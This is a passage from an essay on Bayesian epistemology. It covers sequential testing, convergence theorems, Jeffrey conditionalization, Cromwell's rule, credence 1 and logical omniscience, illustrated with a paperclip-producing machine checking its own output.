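Here α is the limit on the total chance of error. With α set at 1%, the requirements are as follows.

| Clips inspected | Good clips needed |
|---|---|
| 940 | 940 |
| 1,000 | 998 |
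| 10,000 | 9,343 |
| 1,000,000 | 904,046 |

With fewer than 940 clips, even a perfect record isn't enough. If the machine planned a single test of 44 clips and accepted the claim only if all of them were good, its chance of wrongly accepting would also be below 1%, because 0.9^44 is about 0.0097. The larger numbers are needed partly because the machine is free to stop at any time, and partly because the formula used makes the proof simple but requires larger samples. But the margin shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so a process that makes 92% good clips will eventually pass.

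Even with perfect senses, whether an agent can confirm its goal depends on the form of the goal. No sample can verify that a coin has a chance of exactly 0.5 of landing heads, because coins with chances of 0.501 or 0.5001 produce almost the same data, though samples can refute it. *Confirming the Null* (2024) concludes from this kind of result that scientists put too much weight on hypotheses that a quantity has one exact value, since data can never confirm them. Data can confirm that the quantity lies within a range. An engineer who wants clips with an average length of exactly 30 millimetres can't confirm success, but one who accepts anything from 29.9 to 30.1 can, unless the true average lies right on the edge of the range.

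Genin and Kelly (2018), in *Inductive vs. Deductive Statistical Inference*, propose counting these nearly infallible inferences as the statistical form of deduction. But the limit on error is a property of the method, so an agent shouldn't read it as a credence. As with the batch inspection, the right credence after a pass also depends on how likely success was beforehand.

### Why a Bayesian expects to find the truth

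A Bayesian agent doesn't have to choose between "yes" and "no", since it can let its credence rise as the evidence comes in. Joseph Doob, a mathematician, proved a well-known theorem about where that credence ends up. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, state a version for a claim H whose truth the complete data stream settles:

$$P\left(\lim_{n\to\infty} P(H \mid \text{first } n \text{ observations}) = \text{truth value of } H\right) = 1$$

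An agent that updates by conditionalization is certain in advance that its credence in H will approach H's truth value, which is 1 if H is true and 0 if it is false. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a similar theorem in 1982 for claims in a formal logical language. If the possible observations can tell apart any two worlds that the language can describe, the agent gives probability 1 to its credence approaching the truth about every sentence in the language. This includes sentences about infinitely many cases, such as "no site contains a rat".

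Suppose the controller starts with a credence of 0.5 that the island is clear, and believes that a surviving rat would have a 5% chance of entering a trap each night, independently of other nights. After n empty nights, her credence that the island is clear is 1/(1 + 0.95^n), which is about 0.63 after 10 nights, 0.93 after 50 and 0.994 after 100. A surviving rat will eventually enter a trap with probability 1, and her credence will then drop to 0. If the island is clear, her credence will keep climbing towards 1 without ever reaching it.

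The theorem therefore gives no date at which she becomes certain, but she can name a date by which she will probably be close to the truth. The chance that there is a rat and that it avoids the traps for 100 nights is about 0.3%, so on the first night she can say, with probability 0.997, that by night 100 her credence will be within 0.006 of the truth. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, explain that this holds generally for credences that obey countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities.

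All these probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. An agent that starts out certain that a coin lands heads one time in three is also certain that its beliefs will converge to the truth, but they won't if the coin lands heads at any other rate.

### Is that expectation immodest?

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), argues that the theorem is an embarrassment for Bayesians. He accepts that convergence is easy for some problems. If an agent is learning a coin's bias and its prior doesn't exclude any range of biases, it is essentially guaranteed to converge to the true bias, whatever that is. The rat controller does even better, since her credence approaches the truth on every possible stream.

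Belot's objection concerns harder questions, such as whether the tank will run low on only finitely many days. He calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, whatever the agent has seen so far, some further readings would bring its credence to at least one half and others would bring it below that threshold. An adversary can then push the credence back and forth across one half forever, just as it did with the engineer's answers. Belot proves that the streams on which this happens are typical in a topological sense, which a game can illustrate. Two players take turns adding readings to a record, as many as they like each time. A set of streams is typical if the second player can guarantee that the resulting endless record belongs to the set, whatever the first player does.

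Every method, Bayesian or not, has trouble with these questions. Belot's objection to Bayesians is that they have to give probability 0 to the streams on which they would fail. An engineer might sensibly adopt a prior and still think there is some chance that it will fail on the tank's stream, but the theorem implies that this combination is incoherent.

Belot argues that failure isn't limited to far-fetched sceptical scenarios. In these problems the observations eventually exclude every false stream, so nothing stays hidden as a deceiving demon would. Open-minded priors about such questions can also be reasonable. For example, someone watching a physical system that may be chaotic or periodic could reasonably doubt that any finite record would settle which it is.

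Other critics question whether "typical" has much to do with "likely". If a fair coin is tossed for ever, the share of heads will approach one half with probability 1, yet the sequences in which this happens are atypical in Belot's sense. A rule that typical sets must always get positive probability would therefore forbid anyone to treat a coin as fair. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Jessi Cisewski and four colleagues attribute such a rule to Belot and reject it. Nielsen and Stewart think that this misreads him, because his argument needs only the weaker claim that modesty is sometimes permissible. But they still see no explanation of why confidence should ever follow topology. This gap seems to be the weakest point in Belot's objection, though it is still odd that an agent isn't allowed to doubt its own eventual success.

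Elga (2015) replies in *Bayesian humility* that Bayesians can permit the doubt by giving up countable additivity. Bruno de Finetti had already argued that a lottery over all the whole numbers can be regarded as fair, with each ticket having probability 0 although some ticket is sure to win. The controller could treat the night on which a rat first appears as such a lottery. She has a credence of 0.5 that a rat will appear some night, but gives probability 0 to each particular night. After any number of empty traps, her credence that the island is clear is still 0.5, so if it is clear, she will never get closer to the truth.

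Modesty of this kind seems to have serious drawbacks, and it can be worse than failing to learn. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) points out that the credences in these replies can lead an agent towards certainty in something false, and questions whether "modest" is the right word for them. Some convergence results hold without countable additivity, including Leonard Savage's theorem about choosing between finitely many statistical hypotheses from random samples. How much more convergence is possible without it is an open question. In 2021 Nielsen published a theorem that was supposed to identify exactly which credences keep the stronger kind of convergence, in which a single small set of exceptions works for every degree of accuracy. Khan and colleagues refuted it with an example in which the agent's credences approach the truth with probability 1 but no such set exists.

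## Is it ever rational to be fully certain of a fact about the world?

When the machine conditionalized on a passed inspection, its credence that the batch was good rose only to 0.9945, but its credence that the inspection had returned a pass rose to 1. It became fully certain of a fact about the world, and ordinary conditionalization can never lower that credence.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 1 in a claim E and then conditionalizes on new evidence F, which had positive probability. Its new credence in E is the probability of E and F divided by the probability of F. Since the agent assigns zero probability to cases in which E is false, those two probabilities are equal, and its credence in E is still 1. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, gives the example of a scientist who conditionalizes on the outcome of an experiment and later learns that her assistant misreported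 it. If she updates only in this way, no amount of evidence can make her doubt the first report. She could avoid this by never becoming certain of such facts, or by updating in a way that lets her stop being certain.

### Updating by candlelight

Richard Jeffrey preferred to avoid the certainty. In his best-known example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and thinks it is probably green, though it might be blue or even violet. She can't conditionalize on "the cloth is green", because she isn't certain that it is. She may not be able to conditionalize on how the cloth looked either, because, as Jeffrey argues in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, people often can't put such evidence into words. He takes a case from Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in which you are about to hear a recording of either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud reading Shakespeare. When the voice begins, your credence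 that it is Gielgud rises from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Something definite in the sound justifies the change, but you can't describe it, and you might not recognise a correct description if given one.

Jeffrey's rule starts with a partition, which is a list of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the possible colours of the cloth. The experience changes the agent's credences in these claims without necessarily making any of them certain. If P stands for the old credences and Q for the new ones, the agent's new credence in any other claim H is

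$$Q(H) = \sum_i P(H \mid E_i)\,Q(E_i)$$

Suppose a trader wants to know whether the cloth will sell tomorrow. She looks at it by candlelight, and again the next morning in daylight.

| Colour | Chance of selling if it is this colour | Credence before looking | By candlelight | In daylight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Blue | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Violet | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
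| **Credence that it will sell** | | **0.533** | **0.710** | **0.505** |

The candlelight figure is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.71. Because the trader never became certain that the cloth was green, she can change her mind in the morning. If her credence in one of the colours had reached 1, the formula would have given the same result as ordinary conditionalization.

Jeffrey's chapter *Probability* applies the rule to a pathologist who can't settle on one of three diagnoses of a tumour. Her credences in them are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, and the patient's chances of surviving five years under those diagnoses are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, so her credence that the patient will survive that long is about 0.683.

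The formula is correct only if the experience leaves the agent's credence in H given each member of the partition unchanged, a condition called rigidity. The trader's glance may change her view of the colour, but not her view of how well green cloth sells. If she also notices a stain, rigidity fails. In a subtler example from Jeffrey, you pull a green jelly bean from a bag. You know that half of the green beans are lime and half are mint, but you can also see the shade of green, and mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that shade. Your credence in mint should then be 2/3, even though you would say you had learned only that the bean is green.

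Jeffrey's formula follows from the laws of probability when rigidity holds, and Jeffrey accepts that it has no justification when rigidity fails. In *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010) reach a similar conclusion from the principle that an agent should make its beliefs as accurate as possible. They find that Jeffrey's rule violates this principle unless one assumes rigidity, and they derive a different rule for when one doesn't. Psychologists have tested whether people's estimates are rigid, using the candlelight example and two other stories, one in which rigidity seems justified and one in which it doesn't. The answers roughly fitted Jeffrey's principle, and 330 people recruited online gave similar answers to the two other stories.

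Jeffrey's view is called radical probabilism because it doesn't require an agent's beliefs to rest on evidence that is certain. The philosopher C. I. Lewis (not David Lewis) had argued that if anything is to be probable, something must be certain. Otherwise the evidence for a belief would itself be only probable, and so would the evidence for that evidence, without end. Jeffrey replied that an experience can change a credence directly, without first supplying a premise that is certain. In his chapter *Decision*, he recalls meeting the mayor of New York on Broadway. He and his wife ended up with no doubt about who it was, but he saw no hope of stating the sensations that had convinced them, and the police and the man with a moustache whom they saw could all have been actors.

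Even if Lewis is right, that does little to help the machine, because the certainties he had in mind are about how things appear to someone, such as seeming to see something green. The machine could be certain of every such appearance and still be uncertain that it had made 32 good paperclips.

### Where do the new credences come from?

Jeffrey's formula takes the new credences in the colours as given. Someone convinced by tea leaves that the stock market will crash could use the formula to adjust the rest of her beliefs, just as the trader did. The blog post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* uses this example to argue that the formula needs a separate account of which new credences an experience justifies.

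The same kind of experience shouldn't always lead to the same new credences. For example, a trader who already had good reason to think the cloth was blue shouldn't reach 0.6 for green after one dim glance. Rudolf Carnap made a similar point in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. Wagner explains in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* that the new credences reflect all of the agent's evidence, including what it had before the experience.

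Hartry Field therefore proposed that an experience determines the factor by which the odds change. This also removes a puzzle about the order of experiences. If one look always leaves the credence in green at 0.7 and another always leaves it at 0.4, the final credence depends on which look comes last. Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor for each look gives the same result in either order.

Daniel Garber pointed out that Field's proposal has trouble with repeated looks. Suppose a glance raises your credence that a cloth is green from 0.2 to 0.4, which multiplies the odds by 8/3. If every identical glance multiplied the odds by 8/3, five glances would raise your credence to 0.97, although you learned almost nothing new from the last four. The machine had the same problem when it repeatedly used an inspector that might be stuck. The blog post argues that Jeffrey's approach can't solve this,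 because a credence of 0.4 doesn't record whether you have already had the experience you are having now. An agent that could describe the earlier glance would know to discount the new one, but Jeffrey's rule is meant for agents that can't describe their evidence.

*Jeffrey Conditionalization* (Trpin, 2019) shows that an agent can become almost certain of something false even when each of her inputs favours the truth. Freya, a microbiologist, knows that her sample contains either strain A or strain B, and she thinks they are equally likely. Every part of a strain B sample has a certain feature, while each part of a strain A sample has it with probability 0.75. The sample is in fact strain B, so every part has the feature. Freya inspects 40 different parts, and each time she ends up 70% sure that the feature is there. If she uses Jeffrey's rule, her credence in strain A rises to 0.6 after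 one inspection and to about 0.99 after all 40.

This happens because Freya expected to find the feature with probability 0.875 before her first inspection. Ending up only 70% sure of it is therefore evidence against strain B, since only strain A could produce a part without the feature. Even if her initial credence in strain B, the correct strain, is 0.99, two inspections reduce it to 0.53. Trpin also gives a case with five possible strains in which Freya's confidence in the feature alternates between 0.9 and 0.6, and she becomes 99% sure of a false hypothesis after 250 inspections.

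One could blame the 70% figure instead of the rule. Suppose the figure described Freya's instrument, so that each reading was 7/3 times as likely if the feature was present as if it was absent. She should then combine the first reading with her prior expectation, which gives a credence of 0.942 in the feature. Her credence in strain A falls to 0.46, and after 40 such readings her credence in strain B is about 0.998. In *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, Jacobs distinguishes Jeffrey's rule, which corrects an earlier credence, from a rival method due to Judea Pearl, which improves on that credence with additional evidence. Trpin discusses a related reply, that a Bayesian's observations should already take her theories into account. I think the main lesson of the case is not to treat an instrument's score as a finished credence.

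 This is an easy mistake for an agent that can't describe its evidence in any other way.

Jonathan Weisberg raised another objection, about evidence that undermines an earlier observation. Suppose you start with a credence of 0.2 that a cloth is green and 0.1 that the lamp has a green tint, which would make everything look green, and you regard the two as independent. A glance at the cloth raises your credence that it is green to 0.4. If you then learn that the lamp is tinted, your credence should go back to 0.2. But if you used Jeffrey's rule after the glance with only two possibilities, green and not green, the rule keeps the colour and the tint independent, so learning about the tint leaves your credence at 0.4. The reply is to use a finer partition that includes the lighting.

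| Possibility | Before the glance | After, using colour only | After, using colour and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green cloth, white light | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Green cloth, tinted light | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Other cloth, white light | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Other cloth, tinted light | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| **Credence in green on learning of the tint** | **0.2** | **0.4** | **0.2** |

The finer partition gives the right answer, but the blog post points out that it must also cover the state of your eyes, whether you are dreaming, and anything else that could later discredit the glance. Jeffrey's rule was attractive because people can't easily state their evidence in full, and a complete partition isn't much easier to state.

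### The case for always leaving some doubt

The statistician Dennis Lindley held that nobody should give a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 implored the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley wrote that someone who gives probability 0 to the moon being made of green cheese would not change their mind even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese. No evidence can raise a probability of 0, but enough evidence can raise even a very small one substantially. For example, five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, raise a probability of one in a million to about 0.76.

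The principle of regularity is closely related, but it depends on what counts as possible. Tang distinguishes several versions in *Regularity Reformulated*. The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony meant logical possibility, so his version allows an agent to be certain only of logical truths. That seems too strict, since it would forbid you to be certain that you exist or that you are having a particular experience. Other versions count as possible only what is compatible with the agent's knowledge or beliefs. These may be too lenient. If you know that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE, they allow you to give that claim a credence of 1, even though your evidence for it is open to dispute.

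One version of regularity requires an agent to give positive credence to everything it regards as possible. An agent can meet this requirement and still be certain of an ordinary fact if it regards every alternative as impossible. The argument against credence 1 therefore also needs the claim that an agent should never rule out a logically possible alternative.

Shimony defended his version with an argument about bets. He held that rational credences must never lead an agent to accept a set of bets that could lose money but could not make money. Carnap later called this standard strict coherence. Suppose the machine has a credence of 1 that its batch is good. Someone offers it a contract under which it receives nothing if the batch is good and owes £1 million if the batch is bad. The machine calculates an expected loss of zero, so its credences permit it to sign. *The Dutch Book Argument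 for Regularity* calls this an almost-Dutch book. In a true Dutch book, the bets are guaranteed to lose money, whereas here the loss is only possible.

The same blog post shows that an agent can have this problem without giving a credence of 0 to any claim it has considered. Suppose the machine has a credence of 0.9 that the batch will pass inspection, and also 0.9 that the batch will pass and is good. Together, these imply a credence of 0 that the batch will pass and is bad. The machine will sell for £9 a bet that pays £10 if the batch passes, and buy for £9 a bet that pays £10 if the batch passes and is good. If the batch passes and is bad, the machine loses £10. Otherwise it breaks even.

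A defender of credence 1 can answer that the machine is permitted, but not required, to sign the contract, and could adopt a policy of refusing deals that might bring a loss and can't bring a gain. But suppose the contract also pays the machine a penny for signing. At a credence of 1, the expected gain is a penny, so the machine should sign however large the possible loss. This version is harder to dismiss, because almost nobody would accept such terms based on an ordinary fact.

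Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argues against credence 1 by measuring credence on a different scale. Credences of 0.9999 and 0.99999 look almost identical, but their odds are 9,999:1 and 99,999:1. Taking the base-10 logarithm of the odds and multiplying by 10 converts them to decibels, giving about 40 and 50. This scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence can be added together. The machine starts at about 9.5 decibels, and each independent pass adds about 13, so it reaches 22.6 after one pass, 35.6 after two and 48.6 after three. Certainty is at infinity, which no finite number of such passes can reach. Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 shouldn't count as probabilities, just as infinity doesn't count as an ordinary number.

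The logarithmic scale shows how much it takes to be certain, but it doesn't prove that an agent can never be certain. That depends on whether any observation would have had zero probability if the claim were false, which the scale doesn't show.

Cromwell's rule is compatible with the laws of probability, even though those laws require the probabilities of all the possibilities to add up to 1. "The batch is good or it isn't" must have a probability of exactly 1, and the rule allows this because the sentence is a logical truth that gives no information about the batch. A model can seem to make an ordinary fact certain by leaving out a possibility. If it lists only the six faces of a die, it gives a probability of 1 to one of them coming up, although the die could land on its edge. Adding "anything else" to the list removes that certainty without breaking any law, since the probability of 1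 now belongs to the longer list. Cromwell's rule therefore requires a complete list of possibilities rather than a probability theory without 0 and 1, and such a list is harder to write.

### When a possible outcome has probability zero

Some sets of possibilities are too large for Cromwell's rule to apply to every member. Jeffrey describes a spinner that can stop at any point on a circle, with no point favoured over any other. If each point had the same positive probability, however small, enough of them would add up to more than 1. So each point must have probability 0, although the spinner will certainly stop at one of them. Similarly, if the machine treats a paperclip's length as continuous and favours no exact value, it has a credence of 1 that the clip isn't exactly 30 millimetres long.

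The machine has a credence of 1 in a fact about the world, that the clip is not exactly 30 millimetres, but it would be odd to call the machine certain, because it accepts that the clip could be that size. Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, calls such claims "almost certain". His example is a game of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The probability that the game ends is 1, since the chance of only tails halves with each toss, but the game might still go on forever. For Levi, an agent is fully certain only if it also rules out the alternative as a serious possibility.

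David Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to save regularity by allowing infinitesimal credences, which are greater than 0 but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The mathematician Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s how to build a consistent number system that includes them. Each point on the spinner could then have an infinitesimal probability, and an impossible outcome would have probability 0.

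Easwaran (2014) argues in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* that this solution puts too much structure into the numbers. An agent's state already includes a set of possibilities, which separates a point the spinner might hit from an outcome it can't produce. It also includes conditional credences, which needn't be ratios of probabilities. Several mathematicians have defined them directly, so that an agent can have a credence in H given E even if E has probability 0. An agent that learns the spinner's exact resting place can then update on it and come to believe something it had given a credence of 0.

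Replacing credence 0 with an infinitesimal does little to cure stubbornness. If an agent starts with an infinitesimal credence in a claim, evidence that multiplies its odds by 20, or even by a trillion, leaves the credence infinitesimal. According to Easwaran, the agent can reach an ordinary credence only by learning something that was infinitesimally probable, just as an agent starting from 0 must learn something that had probability 0. Because an agent can leave credence 0 in this way, the charge that credence 0 is stubborn is weaker.

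Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, finds a gap in Easwaran's replacement. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 is chosen at random, with every interval of the same length equally likely. One interval runs from 0.8 to 0.9, and another runs from 0.1 to 0.2 but leaves out the single point 0.2. If every possible outcome is more likely than an impossible one, the missing point should make the second interval slightly less likely. Easwaran's tools can't capture this difference, because both intervals have a credence of 0.1, neither contains the other, and an agent who learns that the number is in one of them should have a credence of 0.5 in each. Thong doesn't regard this as decisive, since someone might find a better way to compare the intervals or settle for a partial ranking.

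Hájek (2012), in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?*, goes further and rejects regularity as a requirement of rationality. He rebuts the arguments for it and contends that it conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action. A conflict could arise because an agent that gives every logically possible outcome a positive credence must give some credence to infinitely good outcomes of each of its actions. Every action then has infinite expected value, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

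None of this makes it rational to be certain that a batch of clips is good. The specification allows any length from 29.5 to 30.5 millimetres, and the batch has a positive probability of meeting it and a positive probability of missing it. The spinner shows that Cromwell's rule has exceptions, but they involve outcomes far more specific than most goals.

### Certainty that an agent can lose

The strongest reason to avoid credence 1 was that an agent could never give it up. Several philosophers accept certainty about ordinary facts but deny that it has to be permanent.

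Levi holds that an agent's full beliefs determine which possibilities it takes seriously. While the agent fully believes a claim, it is committed to judging the claim true and gives no weight to the possibility of error. This doesn't commit it to staying certain, because it can revise the belief later if it has good reason. Levi also asks for a justification before an agent adds a full belief. The information it gains must be valuable enough to justify the risk of error. He doesn't recommend Jeffrey's rule, which changes an agent's probability judgements but not its full beliefs.

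Levi's account distinguishes certainty from stubbornness, but a Bayesian still needs a formula for losing certainty, and Rescorla offers one. If the machine is certain that the inspection returned a pass, it assigns probability 0 to a fail. The usual formula would divide by 0 if the machine then learned of a fail, but the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's more general theory can supply credences for such cases. Scientists already rely on this theory, for example when an astronomer learns an asteroid's exact velocity. Because velocity is continuous, that exact value had probability 0 beforehand.

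Under Rescorla's method, an agent's ordinary credences no longer determine what it should believe after a surprise of this kind, so the agent must already have further conditional credences. Rescorla considers this a minor drawback, and argues that replacing conditionalization with Jeffrey's rule everywhere would require sweeping changes to scientific practice. He grants that his method doesn't cover every case in which new evidence undermines an old certainty.

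Timothy Williamson, who identifies an agent's evidence with its knowledge, avoids the problem differently. He starts from a fixed initial probability function and always conditionalizes it on everything the agent knows at the time. Suppose the inspection returned a pass and the machine knows this. The pass then has probability 1, and the batch is good with probability 0.9945. If a misleading maintenance report later destroys that knowledge, the pass is no longer part of the evidence, and the machine calculates again without it. If the inspection had actually returned a fail, the machine could not have known that it returned a pass, so the pass would never have been part of its evidence, however confident the machine was.

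Roger Clarke and Daniel Greco argue that whether an agent has credence 1 in something depends on the context. On Clarke's view, to believe something is to have credence 1 in it, relative to the alternatives one is taking seriously at the time. Those alternatives can change with the stakes. The machine may ignore the possibility that its display is faulty while it sorts clips, but consider it when somebody offers it a penny to risk £1 million. Its credence is then below 1, and it can refuse the offer. This answers the betting argument, but the view needs an account of when an agent should consider more alternatives. A machine would be wrong to ignore a likely fault just because nobody had mentioned it.

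### A difference in bookkeeping or in behaviour?

Some of these disputes are mainly about how to represent the same agent. Suppose one machine always keeps a credence of 0.99999 that its display is correct. Another treats this as certain during routine work, but returns to 0.99999 whenever the remaining doubt could affect a choice. If the second machine always switches in time, both make the same decisions. Calling the second machine "certain" is then a convenient shorthand, and treating the display as correct saves it from tracking every remote fault. Much of the argument over infinitesimals is also about representation, since both sides agree that the spinner could stop at a point that has no positive ordinary probability.

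Other disputes are about what an agent should do. Suppose someone offers the first machine a bet that wins a penny if the display is right and loses £1 million if it is wrong. With a credence of 0.99999 that the display is right, the machine expects to lose about £10 and refuses. A machine that fully believes the display in Levi's sense, and has found no reason to reopen the question, gives the possible loss no weight and accepts the same bet. The first machine might also pay a few pence to check the display again before deciding, while the second would expect to learn nothing from another look.

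## Can an agent be certain of a proof or a calculation?

Cromwell's rule allows an agent to give logical truths, such as the digits of pi, a credence of 1. But a machine whose task is to calculate pi to ten decimal places still has to judge whether it made a mistake.

### Why probability theory has no room for the doubt

The laws of probability require a machine that is certain of its four tray counts to be certain of their sum. The standard defence of this requirement uses bets. If the machine has a credence of only 0.9 that 9 + 8 + 8 + 6 = 31, it will accept 90 pence for a bet that obliges it to pay £1 if the total is 31. The total must be 31, so the machine is bound to lose 10 pence. Bets that guarantee a loss are called a Dutch book, and credences that rule them out are called coherent. Coherent credences must give every logical truth a credence of 1, however hard it is to prove. Philosophers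 call this requirement logical omniscience.

Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ellery Eells with the objection that the betting test is implausibly strong, since a bookmaker can exploit the agent just by knowing a logical fact the agent doesn't. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls the resulting contrast between logical and factual ignorance absurd. He thinks that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

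Logical omniscience also distorts the Bayesian account of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Clark Glymour pointed out that a Bayesian can't explain why this supported the theory. The drift already had a credence of 1, so conditionalizing on it changes nothing. Garber replies that Einstein did learn something new, namely that his theory implied the drift. A logically omniscient agent would have known that as soon as it considered the theory.

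### Making room for logical doubt

I. J. Good, who recognised the problem by 1950, proposed a weaker form of coherence that allows limited reasoners to change their probabilities through thinking alone. Garber finds that a model of this kind gives too little guidance. Suppose a physicist has a credence of 0.5 in a theory and 0.3 that the theory and a certain prediction are both true. If she proves that the theory implies the prediction, the two figures must become equal. She could lower the first to 0.3, raise the second to 0.5 or move both to 0.6, and the model has no rule for choosing among these.

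Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that an agent has to respect a logical fact only once it knows that fact. Before the machine adds up its trays, a total of 32 is still possible as far as it knows, so it is allowed to have a credence of 0.9 in 31, but this is no longer allowed once it has added them correctly. Garber objects that tying coherence to what an agent knows about logic preserves little of the mathematics of probability and brings in the disputed notion of knowledge.

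Garber's solution is to use the Bayesian method like a pocket calculator, for particular problems, and to give up on a scientific robot that can reason about everything. For each problem, the agent lists only the relevant sentences. It treats "The theory implies the drift" as a single sentence with no internal structure, so it can give that sentence a credence between 0 and 1. Suppose the physicist starts with a credence of 0.2 in her theory. She thinks there is a 0.9 chance that it implies the drift if it is true, and a 0.1 chance if it is false. Once she has derived the drift, her credence in the theory rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

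This explains how a proof can count as evidence, but it still requires some omniscience, because the agent must be certain of every truth that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" among the sentences on its list. With 32 sentences, checking one such truth by brute force could take more than four billion combinations of true and false. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) proposes that a single state of mind contains many sets of credences, each governing a different kind of choice. On this view, more batches of obvious logical information become available to the agent as its attention shifts.

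### Should an agent doubt a proof it has checked?

These proposals mainly concern an agent that hasn't yet found a proof. In *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, Christensen (2007) argues that an agent should keep some doubt even after finding one. He imagines proving a fairly complex theorem and checking the proof several times. He is extremely confident that the proof is correct, but he shouldn't bet his house against a nickel on it, because balancing his chequebook has taught him that he can miss a mistake even when he checks repeatedly.

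Christensen argues against the reply that a proof of the theorem also proves he hasn't been led to believe something false, and so removes this doubt. In his example, a colleague tells him that a friend has been drugging people's coffee. The drug makes 99% of those who drink it prone to errors in reasoning, and most of them notice nothing except sweaty palms, which he has. It would be irrational for him to stay certain of the theorem, yet the reply would justify certainty here just as well as in the ordinary case. Even if he is among the immune 1%, he has strong reason to doubt his reasoning and shouldn't ignore it.

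Christensen argues that the same is true of an ideal reasoner that never makes a mistake, because it would still need evidence that it never does. Suppose it could be certain of each theorem it proved while having only moderate confidence in its own logical ability. After proving 10,000 theorems, it could conclude that it had been right 10,000 times in a row and must be extremely reliable. That would be like confirming that a fuel gauge is accurate by comparing its readings with the fuel level, when the only way to know the fuel level is to read the gauge.

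An agent with limited evidence therefore can't fully satisfy three ideals at once: obeying the laws of probability, following the evidence about its own reliability, and letting that evidence affect its confidence in its conclusions. Some philosophers keep logical omniscience as the ideal anyway. The machine can't avoid the conflict by being certain that the sum is 31 and doubting only that its adder works. If it is also certain that the adder printed 31, it must be certain that the adder printed the right answer. Any doubt that the printout is correct must therefore lower its credence in the sum as well.

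### Hume's regress

David Hume had drawn a more sweeping conclusion from human error, that "all knowledge degenerates into probability". In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, he argues that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are certain, but the people who apply them are fallible. He observes that a mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time he goes over it, rises further when his friends approve, and peaks when the whole learned world agrees. He adds that merchants don't rely on the certainty of numbers either. They arrange their accounts so that mistakes show up, presumably by double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction twice.

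Hume argues that even very simple sums are not certain. A long addition is made up of additions of two numbers, so if each of those were certain, the total would be too, and he holds that it is only probable. For example, if someone gets one simple addition in 10,000 wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 additions is about 9.5%.

Hume then applies the same reasoning to probabilities. A merchant who judges that a total is probably right should correct that judgement for his record of mistakes. But his estimate of his record could also be wrong, so he should make a second correction, then a third for possible errors in the second, and so on without end. Hume claims that each correction removes some of the original confidence, until none is left.

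The merchant's confidence would shrink towards zero if each review multiplied it by 0.99. It wouldn't have to if the doubts became smaller quickly enough. For example, if the first review reduced it by 1% and each later reduction were half the previous one, it would still be about 0.98 after infinitely many reviews.

A more basic problem is that multiplying ignores the cases in which the merchant's estimate of his reliability is wrong but his total is right. Suppose that each judgement has a 0.99 chance of being right if the estimate behind it is sound, and a 0.5 chance if it isn't. If q is the probability that the estimate is sound, the probability that the judgement is right is

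$$0.99q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5 + 0.49q$$

To add another level of doubt, the merchant works out q from the same formula.

| Levels of doubt | Confidence if each level multiplies it by 0.99 | Confidence if a judgement can be right despite a bad estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.983 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.980 |

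The last column settles at 0.5/0.51, or about 0.980, because each new level has only 49% of the effect of the one before. With other figures, the confidence could rise, since being unsure of an estimate doesn't always mean that the estimate is too high. For example, a merchant who thinks it equally likely that he gets 98% or 100% of his totals right should have a credence of 0.99 in the next one, just as he would if he were sure that his success rate was 99%.

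Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, raises a deeper objection, that reason doesn't oblige anyone to keep making these corrections. Hume could find no error in the sceptical argument, but he thought that nobody could sincerely believe its conclusion. His explanation was that after the first or second correction, the mind has to strain to follow the reasoning, which then has little influence on what a person believes. The calculation above suggests that belief can persist without this psychological effect. It doesn't refute Hume's first step, though, because the merchant's confidence never gets back to 1.

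### Forty rounds of a test for primes

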